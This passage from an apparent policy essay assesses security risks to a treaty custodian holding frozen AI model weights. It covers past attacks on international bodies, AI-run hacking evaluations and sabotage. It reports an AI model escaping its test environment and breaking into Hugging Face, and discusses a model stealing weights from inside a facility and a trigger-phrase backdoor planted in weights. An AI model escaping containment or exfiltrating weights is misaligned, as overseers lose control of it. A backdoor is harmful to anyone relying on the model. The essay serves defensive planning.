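No custodian exists to test these numbers, but other international bodies hold secrets that governments want, and attackers have broken into several of them.

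In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught Russian military intelligence officers near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018), the officers had brought equipment to intercept and manipulate wifi traffic and were preparing to break into the OPCW's networks. The Dutch stopped the operation before it began and escorted the officers out of the country the same day. The OPCW had just confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent used in Salisbury, in an attack that Britain blamed on Russia. Russia targeted the OPCW despite being a member, which it still is, and a custodian of model weights should expect the same from its own members.

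Attackers got much further at the United Nations in 2019. A leaked internal document listed 42 compromised servers and 25 suspicious ones, nearly all in Geneva and Vienna, according to the Associated Press' *Leaked report shows United Nations suffered sophisticated hack*. The attackers came in through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software and reached the accounts of domain administrators, who control all the other accounts. They cleared the logs that would have shown what they took, so the UN could not tell how much data had left. One UN official thought a state might be responsible. Jake Williams, a former American government hacker, agreed that it looked like espionage but said the most skilled hackers edit logs instead of clearing them. If Williams is right, someone below the top level of skill took control of much of the network.

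The International Committee of the Red Cross lost control of data on more than 515,000 people, including detainees and missing people. The intruders entered on November 9, 2021, and the organisation discovered them 70 days later, on January 18, according to Devex's *ICRC says hack was ‘state-like’ in nature*. In the open letter *ICRC cyber-attack*, the organisation's director-general, Mardini, explained that the intruders had written code to run only on its servers, used a flaw that none of its defences detected and disguised themselves as legitimate users.

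The International Criminal Court has reported two serious attacks. It described the first, in September 2023, as targeted espionage but could not confirm who was behind it (ICC, 2023). The court also revealed that it had narrowly stopped a hostile intelligence officer from joining its staff as an intern. *ICC says cyberattack was espionage attempt* identifies the officer as a Russian spy who posed as a Brazilian in 2022. In June 2025 the court announced that it had detected and contained another sophisticated attack (ICC, 2025). This attack came as The Hague hosted a NATO summit, according to JURIST's *Netherlands dispatch* (2025), and the court did not disclose whether the attackers had obtained sensitive legal data.

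We cannot estimate from these cases whether a vault's yearly risk of theft would be 1% or 30%, because organisations rarely publicise the attacks they repel and never notice some of those that succeed. Only the Russian operation of 2018 has been firmly and publicly attributed to a state. The cases still show that attackers will work hard to rob an international body, and that the victim may never learn what was taken.

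### What a custodian would do differently

Investigators, lawyers and aid workers in these cases needed the files every day, from many places, so their organizations kept them on connected servers that an administrator could open. A custodian of dormant weights could keep them off every network and not give its administrators the keys. An intrusion like the one at the UN would then expose the custodian's email but no readable weights.

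A limit on outgoing data would also have changed the result of a long intrusion. At 10 kilobytes a second, an attacker with 70 days inside, as at the Red Cross, could send out

70 × 86,400 × 10<sup>4</sup> ≈ 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> bytes,

or 60 gigabytes. That is about half of a two-terabyte model after the strongest compression described earlier. The Red Cross could not have used such a limit, because a list of half a million names fits in a small fraction of that space.

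A custodian would have an ordinary office, with email, visitors and interns. Its office network would contain guard rosters, building plans, delivery dates and the names of the people who carry key shares. Attackers would probably target that network first. The custodian should assume that everything on the network will be stolen, and keep off it anything that could help a burglar.

The OPCW escaped a Russian cyber operation in 2018 because its host, the Netherlands, had a capable intelligence service. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* mentions that British counterparts also helped. A custodian would have no spies of its own. A neutral host might be more acceptable to China and the United States, but their intelligence services might give it fewer warnings, and each country would be slow to warn about its own operations. The agreement with the host should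 at least specify who defends the custodian's office network and whether the host's security service may monitor it.

Better-protected organisations have also lost files. In 2016 a CIA programmer copied a large collection of the agency's hacking tools from an internal network. The agency learned of the theft the following year, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material. An internal review found that users had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. Like model weights, the tools could be copied while the originals stayed in place, so nobody noticed anything missing. Vetting staff and keeping the building secret were not enough without strict rules about drives and access.

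### Break-ins run by AI

All of these attacks needed skilled people. Even a large intelligence service has a limited number of them, but AI is removing that limit. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes how in July an AI model in a security test found new flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By mid-August, suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous attacks against several government organisations in an Asian country.

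The Hugging Face break-in was unusually sophisticated. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. These incidents also matter to a custodian because it would have to run deposited models occasionally to test them, and a model capable of such a break-in could steal weights from inside the facility.

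The clearest evidence of what AI can do against good defences is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It let two OpenAI models attack the network with the models' safeguards against hacking switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

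The attacks were cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. AISI had spent five months designing and building the network with a security firm.

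Progress since the spring has been very fast. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a much easier test, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

The December result does not prove that AI could steal weights from a well-run custodian, because the network had no active defenders to notice the attack and respond, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for its predecessor, but none in the top "Elite" category. Widespread damage has not followed either. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, and that AI was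 also helping software makers find and fix flaws faster than ever.

Still, attacks are cheap enough that ten attempts a year is too low an assumption. The SL5 draft plans for an attacker with up to $1 billion, which would pay for about six million runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost. The runs would not be independent, since a method that fails once will often fail again, and repeated failures would alert the defenders. But any system that AI can reach through a network now has to withstand far more attempts than human hackers could make.

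AI-run attacks strengthen the case for offline storage. A laboratory that trains and sells models cannot go offline, so these attacks raise its risk more than they raise a sealed vault's. If they raised each laboratory's yearly risk from 10% to 30%, the chance of at least one theft would go from 41% to 83%, and a vault would lower the expected loss as long as its own risk stayed below 30%. The case for hosted use is strengthened much less, because attackers can probe a service that answers outside requests.

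The risk would also change over the life of the treaty. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task AI could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have since beaten that trend. Task length is not the same as theft risk, so the effect on a vault is a guess. Suppose a facility began with a 2% yearly risk that then doubled every year. The chance of a theft within five years would be

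1 − (0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84 × 0.68) ≈ 51%,

compared with under 10% if the risk stayed at 2%.

A pause that worked would slow this growth, because nobody could lawfully train better AI attackers, and custody would take the best existing ones out of general use. Open-weight models could still catch up with the deposited ones if the pause allowed their development to continue. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. AISI cautions that these results may not predict how soon open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in capability. Anyone designing a facility today should still assume that criminals, as well as governments, will have AI attackers at least as good as GPT-6.2 Astra.

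### Destroying or altering the deposit

States that could use the models have a reason to steal them. A country with few chips would gain little from a stolen frontier model but may gain a lot if its rivals lose theirs, so sabotage attracts a wider range of states than theft does. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to want either to acquire the strongest systems or to keep rivals from having them, and the SL5 draft therefore covers damage and loss as well as secrecy.

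Custody makes destruction more tempting by removing the other copies. A saboteur who wipes a company's servers today achieves little if the company has a backup elsewhere. Under a treaty that requires companies to delete their copies, the custodian's copies are the only lawful ones. Encrypted copies in several countries would protect the file, but the key is a weaker point, because destroying four of its shares is much easier than stealing six. Each holder could keep a spare share in a second place, but that would give thieves another place to steal it from.

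For the purposes of a pause, destruction is much less harmful than theft. The depositor would lose a model worth billions of dollars and would want compensation, but no state would gain the means for a breakout. A custodian should therefore accept more risk of destruction if doing so reduces the risk of theft.

**Alteration** is harder to notice than destruction. Someone could in principle change a small part of a model so that it misbehaves when given a particular phrase and otherwise works normally. If a government got such a model back at the end of the pause and used it for defence, the saboteur would have gained more than by destroying it. The custodian can detect changes to a stored file by checking its hash, and the depositor can repeat the check when the file comes back. Neither check would reveal a change made at the company before the file was first hashed, so the depositor should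 compare the file with earlier checkpoints before handing it over.

Governments could also attack the building. According to Forethought, other countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war if the United States tried to build AGI alone. A pause weakens the motive for such a strike, because the United States would have stopped trying to build it. A dormant vault with copies abroad is also a poor target, because bombing it would not eliminate the model. A joint facility that ran the models would be a more attractive target, particularly if one side believed the other was secretly using it to prepare for war.

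The easiest way to sabotage the custodian may be to fake a theft. An attacker could publish real documents from the custodian's office network and claim to have the weights too. The custodian could ask for proof, such as the numbers at a randomly chosen place in the file, which a bluffer could not provide. But a real thief would have no reason to answer, so a failure to respond would not show that the claim was false. If the depositors panicked and demanded their models back, the attacker would have ended custody without breaching the vault. The treaty should specify in advance what evidence of a theft would justify an early return.

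### Would sharing the benefits reduce the motive?

Forethought would offer benefits to countries outside its project partly to discourage theft, and a country that launched cyberattacks against members would lose them. This could work because a country that can already use a model gains less by stealing it and would risk losing the benefits if caught.

The threat of losing benefits depends on getting caught. Let *V* be what the weights are worth to the thief and *B* what it would lose by forfeiting its benefits. If *p* is the chance that the theft succeeds and *d* the chance that others identify the thief, theft pays when

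*p* × *V* > *d* × *B*.

With a 10% chance of success and a 20% chance of identification, the threat of losing benefits would deter a thief only if those benefits were worth at least half as much as the weights. The threat is weaker when attackers are hard to identify. The UN and the Red Cross could not name their attackers, and neither could the International Criminal Court when it reported the 2023 attack. The threat would not deter a thief that expected never to be identified.

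Access to the models might do more, because it reduces *V* whether or not anyone can identify a thief. It would work best for countries that want AI for medicine, education or business, and much less well for intelligence services that want to run a model in secret, with its safeguards removed and no custodian reading their questions. A custodian has most reason to fear theft by these services, and Russia's operation against the OPCW suggests that the ordinary benefits of membership will not stop them.

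Sharing access also requires hosted use, which is less secure than dormant storage, while a dormant deposit gives other countries no access that they could use or lose. A treaty that relied on dormant storage for security would have to provide the benefits in another way, such as cheap access to models that stay outside custody, or payments from the countries whose companies are furthest ahead.
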